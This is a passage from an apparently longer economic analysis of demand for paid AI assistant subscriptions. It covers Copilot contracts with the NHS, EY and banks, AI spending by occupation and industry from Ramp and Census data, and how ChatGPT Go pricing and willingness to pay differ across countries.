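Tunguz argues that AI companies capture only 3% to 5% of the value they create. He values workers' time at the median American wage of $29.13 an hour and rounds OpenAI's figure of 54 minutes saved a day up to an hour. Over 250 working days, that gives $7,282 per worker. ChatGPT Plus costs $240 a year, or 3% of this value, and Microsoft 365 Copilot costs $360, or 5%. Software sellers typically capture 10% to 15%, he writes, so AI companies have a lot of room to raise prices. At that share of his $7,282, a seat could cost $61 to $91 a month.

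The result depends almost entirely on how much saved time he counts. The table keeps his wage and changes only the time.

| Time saved | Yearly value per worker | Copilot's $360 price as a share of the value |
|---|---|---|
| One hour a day, all useful | $7,282 | 5% |
| 12 minutes a day, all useful | $1,457 | 25% |
| 12 minutes a day, a fifth useful | $291 | 124% |

On HMRC's estimate, Microsoft already captures more than the 10% to 15% of the value that Tunguz considers normal. If only a fifth of the time saved is useful, the employer loses money. Tunguz's wage figure understates the value for many office workers, since it covers all full-time employees and leaves out benefits. At $50 an hour, the last row would be $500, and Copilot's price would still be 72% of that.

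Even if the benefit is large, employers can choose a cheaper rival or a free version, just as individuals can. The Department for Work and Pensions gave all its staff Microsoft's free Copilot Chat in April 2025, just after its trial of the paid version ended.

The department had compared paid Copilot with no Copilot, but from then on its choice was between the paid and free versions. If the free version saved 12 of the 19 minutes, the paid one would add only seven. For a worker who costs $50 an hour, seven minutes a day is worth about $123 a month if all of it is useful and $25 if only a fifth is. In the second case, a $30 seat isn't worth buying, even though paid Copilot saves $67 worth of useful time compared with no Copilot.

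Employers can also buy fewer seats when the price rises. A manager might pay $30 a month for each of 1,000 workers but, at $90, keep seats for only the 200 who use the assistant most. The seller's monthly revenue would then fall from $30,000 to $18,000. Uncertainty about what a seat is worth can also reduce what employers spend. If a firm thinks a seat is equally likely to be worth $100 a month or nothing, it should pay at most $50 for each, and it has good reason to try a few first.

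Some buyers pay more for a product that suits them. Tunguz notes that Gamma, which makes AI presentation software, has more than 600,000 paying subscribers and charges $480 a year, a third more than Copilot. But Microsoft has not acted as though it could easily double the price of an ordinary seat. In July 2026 it raised the price of Microsoft 365 E3, a standard office package, by 8.3% and left the price of Copilot Business unchanged.

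### From pilot to contract

Large employers usually start with a pilot. In the British cross-government Copilot trial, each organisation committed to at least 1,000 licences, according to the UK government. Three of the 12 departments did not continue afterwards, although more than 80% of the trial's users, who weren't paying for Copilot themselves, said they wouldn't want to give it up. The other nine kept their licences, and Microsoft's *AI Data Drop* reports that the government later expanded from 20,000 seats to 31,000.

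Accenture is also buying in stages. Headlines about its Copilot deal mention 743,000 employees, but Quartz (2026) reports that the company was deploying Copilot to 100,000 people, had committed to about 200,000, and aimed to cover its whole workforce eventually. At the list price, 743,000 seats would cost about $195 million a year more than 200,000.

More customers seem to be moving past the pilot stage. Microsoft told investors in July 2026 that the number of large customers giving Copilot to most of their information workers had grown by nearly 75% in a quarter. The number of customers with more than 50,000 seats was over seven times as high as a year earlier.

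Microsoft named 14 of its largest customers on that call. NHS England, EY, KPMG and HSBC account for about 1.4 million seats, and the other ten each bought at least 60,000. The 14 customers have about 2 million seats in total, or 7% of Copilot's 30 million if that figure already includes them all. Several of these companies, including KPMG, Infosys, Tata Consultancy Services and Wipro, advise other businesses on technology. They can use what they learn from their own staff's experience with Copilot to sell services to clients, so the seats may be worth more to them than to an ordinary employer.

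### The NHS contract

NHS England signed up for 505,000 Copilot seats in June 2026. *NHS prescribes half a million Copilot licenses for its paperwork headache* reports that NHS England did not disclose the price and that large public customers rarely pay list price. The Next Web's *NHS England rolls out Microsoft 365 Copilot to 505,000 staff* values the contract at roughly £120 million but doesn't say how many years that covers, which greatly affects the implied discount. The calculation below assumes an exchange rate of $1.30 to the pound.

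| If £120 million covers | Price per seat per month | In dollars | Discount from $30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | £19.80 | $25.70 | 14% |
| Two years | £9.90 | $12.90 | 57% |
| Three years | £6.60 | $8.60 | 71% |

The table assumes that the NHS pays for every seat from the first day. If it pays only as staff join, the price per seat is higher. But the deal also includes Copilot Studio, for building AI agents, and Agent 365, for managing them (Microsoft, 2026), so Copilot's share of the money must be lower than the table shows.

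At £19.80 a month, the seats could be a good purchase even if the 43-minute figure is far too high. For a worker who costs the NHS £25 an hour, that price equals about 48 minutes of work. If she saves 12 minutes a day, the seat covers its price when a little under a fifth of the saved time is useful.

The Next Web reports that NHS England expects the time saved to free the equivalent of 3,600 full-time staff for patient care. If all 505,000 people saved 43 minutes of a seven-and-a-half-hour day, they would free the equivalent of about 48,000 full-time staff. Either NHS England assumes that very little of the saved time will reach patients, or it based the estimate on far fewer users.

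The way the NHS distributes the seats could leave many of them idle. According to NHS England's *500,000 NHS staff to get new artificial intelligence tools*, each hospital trust gets seats based on its headcount, typically starting at around 2,000. A trust doesn't have to show that 2,000 people want Copilot. NHS staff also have the free Copilot Chat (Digital Health, *Major NHS trial of AI-powered productivity tool delivers cost savings*, 2025), so some may see little reason to switch.

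### EY and the E7 bundle

The accounting and consulting firm EY bought 400,000 seats of Microsoft's $99 E7 bundle, which includes Copilot. Microsoft called the deal its largest win for the bundle so far. Within two months of the bundle's launch, hundreds of large customers had bought millions of seats.

At list price, EY's seats would cost $475 million a year. Microsoft's additional revenue is much smaller, because EY was already a customer. EY's *Microsoft Copilot Implementation Services* mentions 150,000 Copilot licences at an earlier stage. If all 400,000 employees also had the $60 E5 package, EY was already paying $342 million a year at list prices, and the move to E7 added $133 million. Any volume discount would change these figures, and neither company has published one.

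EY is also an unusual buyer because it sells Copilot services to its own clients. EY (2026) announced that it and Microsoft would jointly invest more than $1 billion in helping businesses adopt AI, and EY calls itself "Client Zero" for that work. A firm with no Copilot services to sell would have to justify the same purchase by what its own staff gained.

Bundles can make Copilot easier for an employer to approve. A customer that already has E5 can add Copilot alone for $30 or move to E7, which includes Copilot, for $39, so E7's identity and agent-management tools add only $9. A finance director who has doubts about Copilot may still approve the bundle because the security department wants the other tools. Copilot is also harder to cancel in a bundle, since the employer would lose the discount.

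### Renewals and idle seats

Employers can see which seats their staff use. The Department for Business and Trade took weekly figures on active users from Microsoft's dashboard, and an employer with such data can withdraw licences from people who never open the product. At Accenture, 89% of a group of about 200,000 licensed users were active in a month. The other 11%, about 22,000 seats, would cost about $7.9 million a year at list price.

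Public figures rarely show cancelled seats. Microsoft reports net additions, or new seats minus cancelled ones. If it reported 10 million net additions in a quarter, it might have sold 10 million seats and lost none, or sold 12 million and lost 2 million. The difference matters for a forecast because a seller that keeps losing customers has to find new ones every year just to stay the same size.

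Microsoft says that new customers now take days instead of months to reach high usage, which should help renewals. But an employee who opens Copilot once a month counts as active, and if her time costs $50 an hour, that one session would have to save her 36 useful minutes to cover the price of the seat. Microsoft has also begun charging for some Copilot tasks by use, so employers that renew may have to budget for usage as well as seats.

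## How demand differs between occupations and industries

Software engineers account for most of what firms spend on AI, although they are a small minority of the people who use it at work. As a result, firms spend close to the per-worker average on very few workers.

Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill payment, tracks what its American business customers pay AI companies. Ramp's lead economist, Kharazian (2026), reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that the median firm that pays for AI spent $16.32 per employee on it in October. The median was $801 among the top 10% of spenders and $10,200 among the top 1%.

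Suppose there are 100 firms of equal size. One spends $10,200 per employee each month, nine spend $801 and the other 90 spend $16.32. The average is about $189, more than eleven times what the typical firm spends. If employers spent that average on each of the 55 million American workers in the middle definition of white-collar work, the total would be $125 billion a year. At $16.32 per worker, it would be less than $11 billion, and even that assumes every employer pays for AI.

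Much of this money isn't spent on assistants. Ramp also counts API charges and tokens, the small units of text by which AI companies bill for usage. Kharazian finds that 1% of the businesses in Ramp's data account for 80% of OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue there. Most of those businesses are venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services.

### Use by occupation

AI use is spread much more evenly than spending. The Real-Time Population Survey, a national online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64, measures every quarter whether workers use generative AI for their job. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026) publish the results by occupational group in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*.

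| Occupational group | August 2024 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 54% | 78% |
| Management | 56% | 72% |
| Business and financial operations | 48% | 60% |
| Legal | 17% | 53% |
| All employed adults | 33% | 45% |

Applying the May rates to the government's headcounts gives about 18 million AI users in the computing, management and business groups together. These groups have 17% of employees but 26% of all Americans who use AI at work.

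Estimates for small occupational groups vary widely between survey waves. According to Bick and colleagues, AI use among legal workers rose to 67% in late 2025, then fell to 53% by May. That drop probably overstates any real decline. Each wave includes roughly 3,500 workers, so if 1% have legal jobs, the legal estimate is based on about 35 people, with a margin of error of about 17 points. The average of the last four waves, 61%, is more reliable. Even in the much larger business and financial group, use fell from 48% to 31% in one quarter and later recovered.

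Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, pooled four survey waves with nearly 14,000 workers to calculate rates for individual occupations. The table shows some of the highest and lowest rates, plus a few others from the summary in Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026).

| Occupation | Share who use AI at work |
|---|---|
| Information security analysts | 85.4% |
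| Public relations specialists | 80.4% |
| Chief executives | 79.7% |
| Personal financial advisors | 79.7% |
| Software developers | 78.8% |
| Special education teachers | 70.9% |
| Medical secretaries and administrative assistants | 16.8% |
| Licensed practical and vocational nurses | 10.4% |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 7.6% |

Public relations specialists and chief executives are as likely to use AI as programmers. Software firms therefore can't expect many more customers just because coding is unusually suited to AI. Developers stand out for how much they use AI and how much their employers pay for it.

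The low figures for receptionists and medical secretaries show that forecasts based on exposure scores can overestimate use. Office support, the largest group in the middle definition, had the highest score in Arnon's calculation, but Bick and colleagues find that clerical workers generally use AI less than such scores predict. For medical secretaries, the predicted rate was 61%, more than three times the actual rate. Privacy rules may keep some of these workers from using AI, and others may have little say in which software they use. Across occupations, the exposure measures explain between 5% and 53% of the variation in use, depending on the measure.

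There is also a lot of room for growth within occupations. Only about 16% of workers are in occupations where more than 70% of people use AI, while about 40% are in occupations where between 20% and 50% do. Age, education and sex explain little of the difference between users and non-users in the same occupation, according to Equitable Growth, but experience seems to matter. People who have used AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks.

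If use spreads as workers learn from experience, sellers could find many new customers in occupations they already serve, though these customers may not use AI heavily. The average time that work users spend with AI each week has stayed flat since late 2024, even as the number of users has grown.

### Who pays, by occupation

Few surveys cover both people's occupations and who pays for their AI, but Epoch AI's July 2026 poll with Ipsos did. Epoch AI sorted the 469 people who had used AI for work into five occupational groups and compared the shares whose main plan was free, personally paid, employer-provided, or both personal and employer-provided. Its combined employer figure includes people who answered "both", because the employer pays for at least part of their access.

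The groups contain between 49 and 207 people, too few for a precise ranking. If half of a group had an employer's plan, the 90% confidence interval would run from 39% to 61% for the smallest group and from 44% to 56% for the largest. Epoch AI's intervals are wider because they also allow for unequal weighting of the answers. Epoch AI advises readers to look for large differences between groups and not to rely on the exact levels.

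The groups are also very broad. One combines managers and lawyers with teachers, doctors and nurses, so its figure would average a law firm that pays for all its lawyers' plans with a school that pays for none. Another combines sales with office support. A seller that wants to know whether accountants are better customers than lawyers would need a much larger poll.

### Paid adoption by industry

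Ramp's data cover more than 85,000 businesses and show which industries pay for AI. *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (Nolan, 2026) put the share of Ramp's customers that paid for AI in August at 56.1%. Ramp has since revised that figure to 55.2%, and reports 55.9% for September. Kharazian gives 56.8% for October. The August revision is about as large as a typical month's growth, so a single month's change means little.

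*Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), a FRED Blog post from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, concludes that AI use varies much more by industry than by firm size. In September, the gap between the highest and lowest industries was 47 percentage points, compared with 16 points between large and small businesses.

The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey gives much lower figures than Ramp's. The table compares the two where both are available. The Census figures by industry come from the Minneapolis Fed's *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly*.

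| Industry | Paid for AI (Ramp, September 2026) | Used AI (Census Bureau) |
|---|---|---|
| Information, including software and publishing | 79.9% | nearly 40% |
| Finance and insurance | 73.7% | slightly lower than information |
| Manufacturing | 60.9% | about 12% |
| Retail | 49.9% | – |
| Construction | 43.2% | – |
| Health care | 42.5% | about 20% |
| Hotels and restaurants | 33.0% | – |
| All businesses | 55.9% | 19.8% (May 2026) |

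Spending per worker can be low even where a high share of firms pay for AI. According to Ramp's summer data, reported by TechInformed, the median business with fewer than 25 employees spent $23 per employee a month on AI, while the median business with 100 or more spent $3. At $3 per employee, a company of 1,000 people could buy $20 seats for 150 of them, or 15% of its staff. The median was $76 per employee at venture-backed businesses and $7 at those owned by private equity.

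Ramp's data probably misses some of what larger employers spend on AI. It leaves out AI features built into other software, and its breakdown by provider has no line for Microsoft, whose Copilot many large firms buy along with their office software.

### Why Ramp and the Census Bureau disagree

Ramp's national figure is nearly three times the Census Bureau's, mostly because the two cover different groups of businesses. Ramp's covers firms that chose its cards and payment software, which probably include a higher share of young technology companies than the economy as a whole. The Census Bureau surveys a nationally representative sample, which includes many small shops, builders and restaurants that are missing from Ramp's data.

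Ramp and the Census Bureau also define adoption differently. Ramp counts a firm if it made any payment for AI during the month, so one $20 plan on a company card is enough. The Census Bureau asks whether the firm used AI in any business function during the previous two weeks (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*). A firm that pays for a plan nobody opens therefore counts only in Ramp's figure. Firms whose staff use only free tools should count only in the Census figure, which should push it above Ramp's. Ramp's figure is higher despite this, so the differences that push the other way must be large.

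The wording of the Census question used to make the gap even wider. Until late 2025, the survey asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services", so a builder who used ChatGPT to write to customers could reasonably have answered no. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* reports that official estimates of business AI use stayed between 3% and 9% for two and a half years. In November 2025, the Bureau changed the question to cover any business function. From December to May, the estimates were between 17% and 20%, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

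Counting firms instead of workers lowers the Census figure further. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, but that those firms had 32% of employees. The percentages differ because the firms using AI were larger on average. For example, if 14 of 90 firms with five workers each and four of ten firms with 100 each use AI, then 18% of firms use it, but they employ 32% of workers. The share of employees is more useful for estimating the number of seats, though it still includes everyone at a firm where only one department uses AI.

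Surveys of workers give still higher figures. In the Real-Time Population Survey, Bick and colleagues found that 41% to 43% of workers used AI for their jobs in the same winter. Even if every employee of the firms in the 32% used AI, about a tenth of all workers would have to be using it elsewhere. Some of them work for governments or for themselves, which a survey of businesses wouldn't cover. Others may use a free or personal plan without telling the person who fills in the Census form. But the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* attributes most of the earlier gap between worker and firm surveys to measurement, not to secret use.

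The Census survey is still useful for tracking growth, because firms seem to predict their own adoption fairly well. At the start of 2025, about 9% of firms planned to use AI within six months, and adoption in June matched this (Federal Reserve, 2026). For the first half of 2026, just over 20% expected to use it, and the figure in early May was 19.8%. Between 20% and 23% now expect to be using it within six months. This growth is steady, but far smaller than the increase some revenue forecasts depend on.

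### Software development

Engineering departments accounted for 72% of the spending that Kharazian could assign to a department in October. Ramp divides a firm's spending by all its employees, so the amount per developer depends on how many developers the firm has. The table gives rough figures for three imaginary firms with 100 employees each, assuming engineering accounts for 72% of their spending.

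| Type of firm | Monthly spending per employee | Assumed number of developers | Monthly spending per developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | $16.32 | 10 | $118 |
| Top 10% | $801 | 40 | about $1,440 |
| Top 1% | $10,200 | 60 | about $12,200 |

The first figure is close to the $100 price of a premium seat from OpenAI or Anthropic. That figure may be too high, because a typical firm probably spends a smaller share of its AI budget on engineering than the heaviest spenders do. The other two figures are far above the price of any seat, so most of that money must be for usage.

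Some executives have suggested spending as much on AI as on an engineer's salary. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* found that even the top 1% of firms were spending less than half that much, then about $7,450 a month per employee. The October figure of $10,200 would be at most about two thirds of a typical engineer's salary.

These figures change a lot after publication. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reported that spending in the top 1% fell 9.7%, from $7,976 in July to $7,205 in August, and suggested engineers' holidays and falling prices as possible reasons. Ramp later revised the August figure to $8,568, which is more than it had reported for July.

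Employers also seem willing to keep paying for developers' subscriptions when prices change. Microsoft introduced usage-based billing for GitHub Copilot, its programming assistant, in the spring of 2026. The company says that business seats continued to grow and that revenue "accelerated over 60%" from one quarter to the next. GitHub Copilot has 50 million users, but that isn't a count of paid seats, and Microsoft does not publish a renewal rate.

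### Law

Lawyers are a small group who might pay high prices. If a million legal workers each had a specialist assistant at a hypothetical price of $500 a month, sellers would receive $6 billion a year. That is nearly half the revenue from all 55 million white-collar workers under the middle definition at $20 a month.

Such a price is possible because a lawyer's time is expensive. If that time costs $150 an hour, a $500 monthly seat would pay for itself if it saved three hours and 20 minutes of useful time a month. But a law firm can also buy ordinary seats at $20, so the specialist product has to save about three hours and 12 minutes more than the ordinary one, perhaps by searching case law more reliably.

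How a law firm charges clients affects how much it would pay for AI assistant subscriptions. If it charges by the hour, it earns less when work takes less time, unless its lawyers fill the freed hours with other cases. If it charges a fixed fee, it keeps the whole saving.

According to Equitable Growth, workers use AI more than exposure scores predict for some tasks, such as legal research, and less for others, such as checking documents for accuracy and compliance. Law firms do both every day. The survey measures use, not spending, so the 61% average for legal workers could largely reflect free and $20 plans. It is not evidence that firms are buying or renewing specialist assistants.

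### Finance

Banks have placed some of the largest known orders for seats. HSBC committed to 200,000 seats of Microsoft 365 Copilot and Wells Fargo bought at least 60,000, according to Microsoft. At the list price of $30 per seat per month, HSBC's order would be worth $72 million a year and Wells Fargo's at least $21.6 million, before any discount. The commitments are recent, so the banks' first renewals will be a better test of how much they value the seats.

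Most bank employees will probably have the same general assistant as office workers elsewhere, but they often get specialist features through products they already use. Microsoft worked with LSEG, the owner of the London Stock Exchange, to add AI to LSEG Workspace, where finance professionals can now ask complex questions about market data. If LSEG raises the price of Workspace, the extra revenue will look like financial data revenue, and an estimate that counts only assistants would miss it.

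Finance is also well represented in Ramp's top 1% of spenders, whose spending per employee equals the list price of 340 Copilot seats. An average for the industry would therefore combine a bank clerk's $30 seat with the bills of a small venture-backed company that runs AI all day.

### Health care

In health care, a product designed for one task has spread among people who make little use of general assistants. Microsoft's Dragon Copilot listens to a doctor's conversation with a patient and drafts the clinical notes. Microsoft expects its software to handle more than 100 million patient visits in 2026. The software handled 28 million between April and June, twice as many as a year earlier.

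The 28 million visits a quarter still come from a small share of clinicians. A doctor who sees 15 patients a day for 60 working days has 900 visits a quarter, so 28 million visits would be the full caseload of about 31,000 doctors. If doctors used the software for only a third of their visits, about 93,000 doctors would be using it. The United States alone has 9.8 million health practitioners and technicians. At a hypothetical price of $200 a month each, 93,000 users would bring in about $220 million a year.

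Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, gave Dragon Copilot to more than 4,000 clinicians after a study found that this kind of software reduced burnout by 21%. Hospitals may therefore value it for more than the time it saves. Expanding after a study is also better evidence of demand than a first order, although it isn't a renewal.

Surveys may miss some of this use because, as Bick and colleagues warn, workers may not report AI that runs in the background. A doctor whose software writes her notes might not think of herself as using generative AI. The low rates for nurses and medical secretaries are probably real, since much of their work involves patients or sensitive records. A hospital therefore seems to have good reason to pay for notes software for its doctors but much less reason to buy a general assistant for everyone.

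### Whether demand is spreading beyond coding

Kharazian told Nolan in September that, apart from coding agents, AI companies hadn't built a product that meaningfully raises productivity for most white-collar workers. His spending data fit that view. Engineering and customer support make up 85% of classified spending, leaving about 15% for all other departments, including sales, finance, law and human resources.

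Customer support's share of classified spending grew from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October. But Kharazian thinks much of this money may pay for chatbots that answer customers. If so, this spending creates few seats for office workers, and could reduce the number of those workers if firms need fewer support staff.

Median spending per employee rose by 93 cents in October, or about 6%, while in the top 1% of firms it rose by more than $800, or 9%. Paid adoption has also been growing in less technical industries. In September it rose by 1.9 percentage points in construction and 1.6 in retail, and was flat in the information sector. A construction company that buys its first two seats raises the adoption rate as much as a large buyer does, but it adds almost nothing to revenue.

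Some firms have tried assistants and dropped them. When the share of Ramp's customers paying for AI fell from 42.5% to 42% one June, Kharazian told Holmes, in *Why Some Companies Are Canceling ChatGPT Subscriptions*, that more companies were cancelling corporate chatbot plans. The share has since risen by almost 15 points.

Microsoft reports that the number of large customers giving Copilot to most of their information workers grew by nearly 75% in a quarter, though it doesn't give the number itself. It also says that people use Copilot about as much each week as they use Outlook and Teams. Employers are paying for AI help with recruiting too, which is ordinary office work. LinkedIn's AI tools for recruiters have customers at more than 20,000 companies, and seats grew by 140% in a quarter.

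Large employers are clearly buying assistants for people who don't write code. They are paying about $30 or less per person, while the heaviest users of AI for coding cost their employers hundreds or thousands of dollars. Microsoft's evidence doesn't refute Kharazian's claim, because an employer can buy seats before it knows whether they raise productivity. The British trials found only modest time savings for office staff. But Kharazian's data largely miss Copilot, so they can't rule out broad demand for seats either.

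Office workers could spend more on AI subscriptions if they take on some technical work. In *Work at the Frontier*, an OpenAI study, Chin and Richmond (2026) found that 16.8% of work-related ChatGPT messages concerned tasks that traditionally belong to another occupation. Engineering and marketing tasks were among those that spread most widely. The share may be too high, because assigning messages to occupations is difficult. Bick and colleagues found that more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations in an earlier dataset were classed as editing documents, a task that official lists assign to occupations with only 2.4% of workers. Still, an accountant who uses a coding agent to build her own reconciliation tool may need a $100 seat instead of a $20 one, and the extra spending would not come from the engineering department's budget.

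## How demand and prices differ between countries

Most of the evidence on what individuals and employers spend comes from the United States, where $20 is a small part of an office worker's monthly pay. The middle definition of white-collar work covers 560 to 670 million people worldwide. At $20 a month each, the midpoint of 615 million gives an addressable market of $148 billion a year. But about three fifths of them live outside high-income countries. Most of that group earn far less than an American, many can buy a cheaper plan than ChatGPT Plus, and those in mainland China can't officially buy ChatGPT.

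### What $20 means on different salaries

The table shows the share of a month's pre-tax pay that a $20 plan would take in five countries. The last column gives the price that would take the same share of an average American's pay.

| Country | Assumed monthly pay | $20 as a share of pay | Equivalent price for an average American |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $5,800 | 0.3% | $20 |
| Germany | $5,500 | 0.4% | $21 |
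| Brazil | $1,200 | 1.7% | $97 |
| India | $600 | 3.3% | $193 |
| Nigeria | $250 | 8.0% | $464 |

The American figure is the average wage of about $70,000 a year. The other four are round assumptions about what an office professional might earn. Pay varies a lot within each country, but the gaps between countries are too large for better data to remove. If the Indian professional earned $1,200 a month instead of $600, a $20 plan would still take nearly five times as large a share of her pay as it would of the average American's.

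Adjusting salaries for the local cost of living would make the plan look more affordable than it is. Rent and food cost less in India than in the United States, so $600 buys more of them there, but those lower prices don't reduce the cost of a plan priced in dollars.

Some people in poorer countries pay American prices, especially if they have customers abroad. For *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, Hasan (2026) interviewed 30 Bangladeshi online freelancers in mid-2025. Twenty-one used generative AI in their work, and two mentioned ChatGPT Plus by name. One participant said that freelancers he knew had once refused to design a logo for less than $5, but that people now charged one, two or three dollars. He blamed inexperienced freelancers first, then design templates and AI. At those prices, a designer who once had to sell four logos to pay for a month of Plus now has to sell at least seven.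 These interviews illustrate the problem but don't measure how many freelancers would subscribe.

### Cheaper plans and local prices

OpenAI launched its low-cost Go plan in India in August 2025 and then extended it to 170 more countries. By January 2026, when OpenAI began selling it everywhere ChatGPT is available, Go was the company's fastest-growing plan.

The table compares Go's American price with its local prices in India, the Philippines and Pakistan. The Indian price comes from Business Today's *ChatGPT Go, Gemini Pro, Perplexity Pro* (2026). The Philippine and Pakistani prices are launch prices from Gulf News' *ChatGPT Go launches in Philippines, Pakistan & 14 more countries*. The conversions assume 90 Indian rupees, 58 Philippine pesos and 280 Pakistani rupees to the dollar.

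| Country | Monthly price of Go | In dollars | Discount from the US price |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $8 | $8.00 | – |
| Philippines | 300 pesos | about $5.20 | 35% |
| Pakistan | 1,400 rupees | about $5.00 | 38% |
| India | 399 rupees | about $4.40 | 45% |

Go costs $4.40 in India and $8 in the United States, so the discount for living in India is $3.60. Comparing the Indian price with the $20 price of Plus would overstate this discount, because $12 of the $15.60 difference is the gap between Plus and Go, which Americans can also save by choosing the smaller plan.

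That discount is also small compared with the difference in pay. Go costs an Indian professional earning $600 a month 0.7% of their salary, about twice the share that an average American pays for Plus. If the $4.40 price includes India's 18% sales tax, about $3.75 is left for OpenAI.

Price discrimination means charging different groups of customers different prices for the same product. Suppose 100 workers in a rich country would each pay up to $20 a month for a plan, and 100 in a poorer country would each pay up to $5. With a single price, the seller earns the most by charging $20, which brings in $2,000 a month, all from the rich country. Charging $20 in the rich country and $5 in the poorer one brings in $2,500.

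Each rich-country customer who finds a way to buy at the lower price costs the seller $15, so 34 of them would wipe out the extra $500. If each subscriber uses $3 worth of computing a month, the poorer country adds only $200 in profit, and 14 such customers would be enough to erase it. That gives the seller a reason to offer poorer countries a plan with usage limits too low for heavy users in New York, rather than just a cheaper Plus.

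OpenAI bills for Go in dollars except in a limited set of countries. Of the 16 Asian countries in the launch that Gulf News describes, only Malaysia, Thailand, Vietnam, the Philippines and Pakistan had billing in their own currency. Elsewhere, customers bear the exchange-rate risk. If a currency loses a third of its value against the dollar, an $8 plan costs 50% more in local money, even if salaries haven't risen. Where OpenAI bills in local currency, the price may differ from the converted US price, according to its help page on currencies. That page covers only standard plans, not Enterprise, so it doesn't show whether a large employer in Brazil pays less per seat than one in the United States.

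Surveys don't yet show what price would suit each country. Kirk and colleagues collected bids for AI subscriptions from 530 people in 52 countries, about ten per country, which is far too few to compare Brazil with Germany. The other studies that put a monthly value on AI used American respondents. For most of the world, estimates of willingness to pay therefore have to start from sellers' current prices, which may be poorly chosen.

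### India's free year

In India, OpenAI gave a free year of Go to people who signed up from 4 November 2025. Customers of two large mobile operators also got other companies' paid plans for free. Jio customers got Google AI Pro, and Airtel customers got the AI search plan Perplexity Pro.

These offers make it hard to tell how many Indians would pay, because people who accept a free plan have shown only that they want it for free. Under the deals with mobile operators, the operator might pay the AI company a small fee for each customer, or might pay nothing. If it pays a fee, a free user brings in some revenue, though far less than the list price.

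It is too early to know how many free ChatGPT Go users will keep paying. According to Business Today's *Your free ChatGPT Go year may end soon* (2026), the first free subscriptions reached their anniversary on 4 November 2026. They renew at 399 rupees a month unless the user cancels. OpenAI has published no conversion rate, and early figures would overstate lasting conversion because some people will pay once only because they forgot to cancel. If 20 out of 100 free users paid in the first month and 12 of them cancelled when they noticed the charge, the lasting conversion rate would be 8%, not 20%.

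OpenAI announced in early December that it had more than 100 million paying subscribers. That total could include anyone whose free year ended in November and who didn't cancel, even if they had paid only once.

OpenAI seems to expect many Indian users to find the full price too high. *ChatGPT Go India Users Get Three Months For Just ₹99* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that some users who try to cancel are offered three months at 99 rupees a month. The offer may appear after a user complains about the price in the cancellation survey and names Gemini as the alternative. The three months cost 297 rupees in total, less than the normal price of one month. The discount may still make sense for OpenAI if enough people stay on afterwards, but a subscriber count would not distinguish these users from those paying four times as much.

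Even very successful conversion would add modest revenue. Ten million Indian Go subscribers paying full price would bring in about $530 million a year, the same as 2.2 million American Plus subscribers.

OpenAI can also use adverts to earn money from Indians who won't subscribe. In August 2026 it announced adverts for the free and Go plans in India, one of its largest markets, according to IANS's *ChatGPT to run ads in India for users of Free, Go tiers* (2026). Advertising brings in about $1 per user per year worldwide, and probably less in India. A full-price Go subscription brings in about $53 a year, so converting one free user in 50 earns at least as much as showing adverts to all 50.

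### Seats where wages are low

A seat is also worth less to an employer where wages are low. For an American worker who costs $50 an hour, a $30 seat pays for itself if it saves 36 minutes of useful time a month. For a worker who costs $5 an hour, it has to save six hours a month, or about 17 minutes per working day. HMRC estimated that Copilot saves only 12 minutes a day. At $5 an hour, that is worth $21 a month even if the worker uses every minute well, so the employer would lose money on the seat.

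Yet some of the largest buyers of Copilot are Indian companies. Infosys, Tata Consultancy Services and Wipro have each bought at least 60,000 seats. At list price, their 180,000 or more seats would cost at least $65 million a year, the price of 1.2 million Go subscriptions in India.

These companies sell services to clients in richer countries, so an hour of an employee's time can be worth much more to them than it costs. Suppose a programmer costs $5 an hour and does fixed-price work that brings in $30 an hour from a foreign client. If Copilot frees one hour a month and the company fills it with other paid work, the seat pays for itself. An accounting firm with only local clients has no such margin. Big orders from exporters are therefore weak evidence of demand among Indian employers in general. Some of the seats may also belong to staff outside India.

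### Use at work in Europe

Both prices and the share of workers who use AI vary between countries. The share varies widely even within Europe, though much of the continent is rich.

*From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) uses the 2024 European Working Conditions Survey, for which interviewers spoke face to face with about 36,600 employed and self-employed people in 35 countries. The survey drew a random sample in each country, so it avoids the bias of online panels towards people who are comfortable with technology. Interviewers asked whether people used AI "that simplifies complex mental tasks or makes recommendations" at work, and gave ChatGPT as the first example.

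Overall, 12% said yes. The share ranged from under 3% in Bosnia and Herzegovina to about a quarter in Luxembourg, and was generally higher in northern and western Europe than in the south and east. In the United States, about a third of workers used generative AI for their jobs in August 2024, although that figure comes from an online survey with a different question.

The European data are old for a fast-changing subject, since most of the interviews took place in the first half of 2024. Henseke cites newer figures from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. In 2025, 32.7% of people aged 16 to 74 had used generative AI in the past three months, and 46.1% of those had used it for work. That is 15% of the age group, or about 23% of workers if two thirds of the age group had jobs. The share of EU firms with at least ten employees that used AI rose from 13.5% in 2024 to 20% in 2025.

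Occupation explains part of the variation. Henseke ranked occupations by how many of their jobs consist largely of tasks that language models can speed up. In the least exposed fifth, 1.5% of workers used AI, compared with nearly 25% in the most exposed fifth. Much of this gap reflects the kind of people and firms in exposed occupations. Workers in an occupation one standard deviation more exposed than another were 10.1 percentage points more likely to use AI, but the difference fell to 4.9 points after Henseke adjusted for education, computer use, employer size, industry and other factors.

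People in the same occupation used AI at very different rates in different countries. In countries with high overall use, people in jobs exposed to AI were much more likely than others to use it. In Romania and Portugal, even people in these jobs rarely did. A forecast that treats accountants in Bucharest and Luxembourg as equally likely customers would therefore be wrong for reasons unrelated to price.

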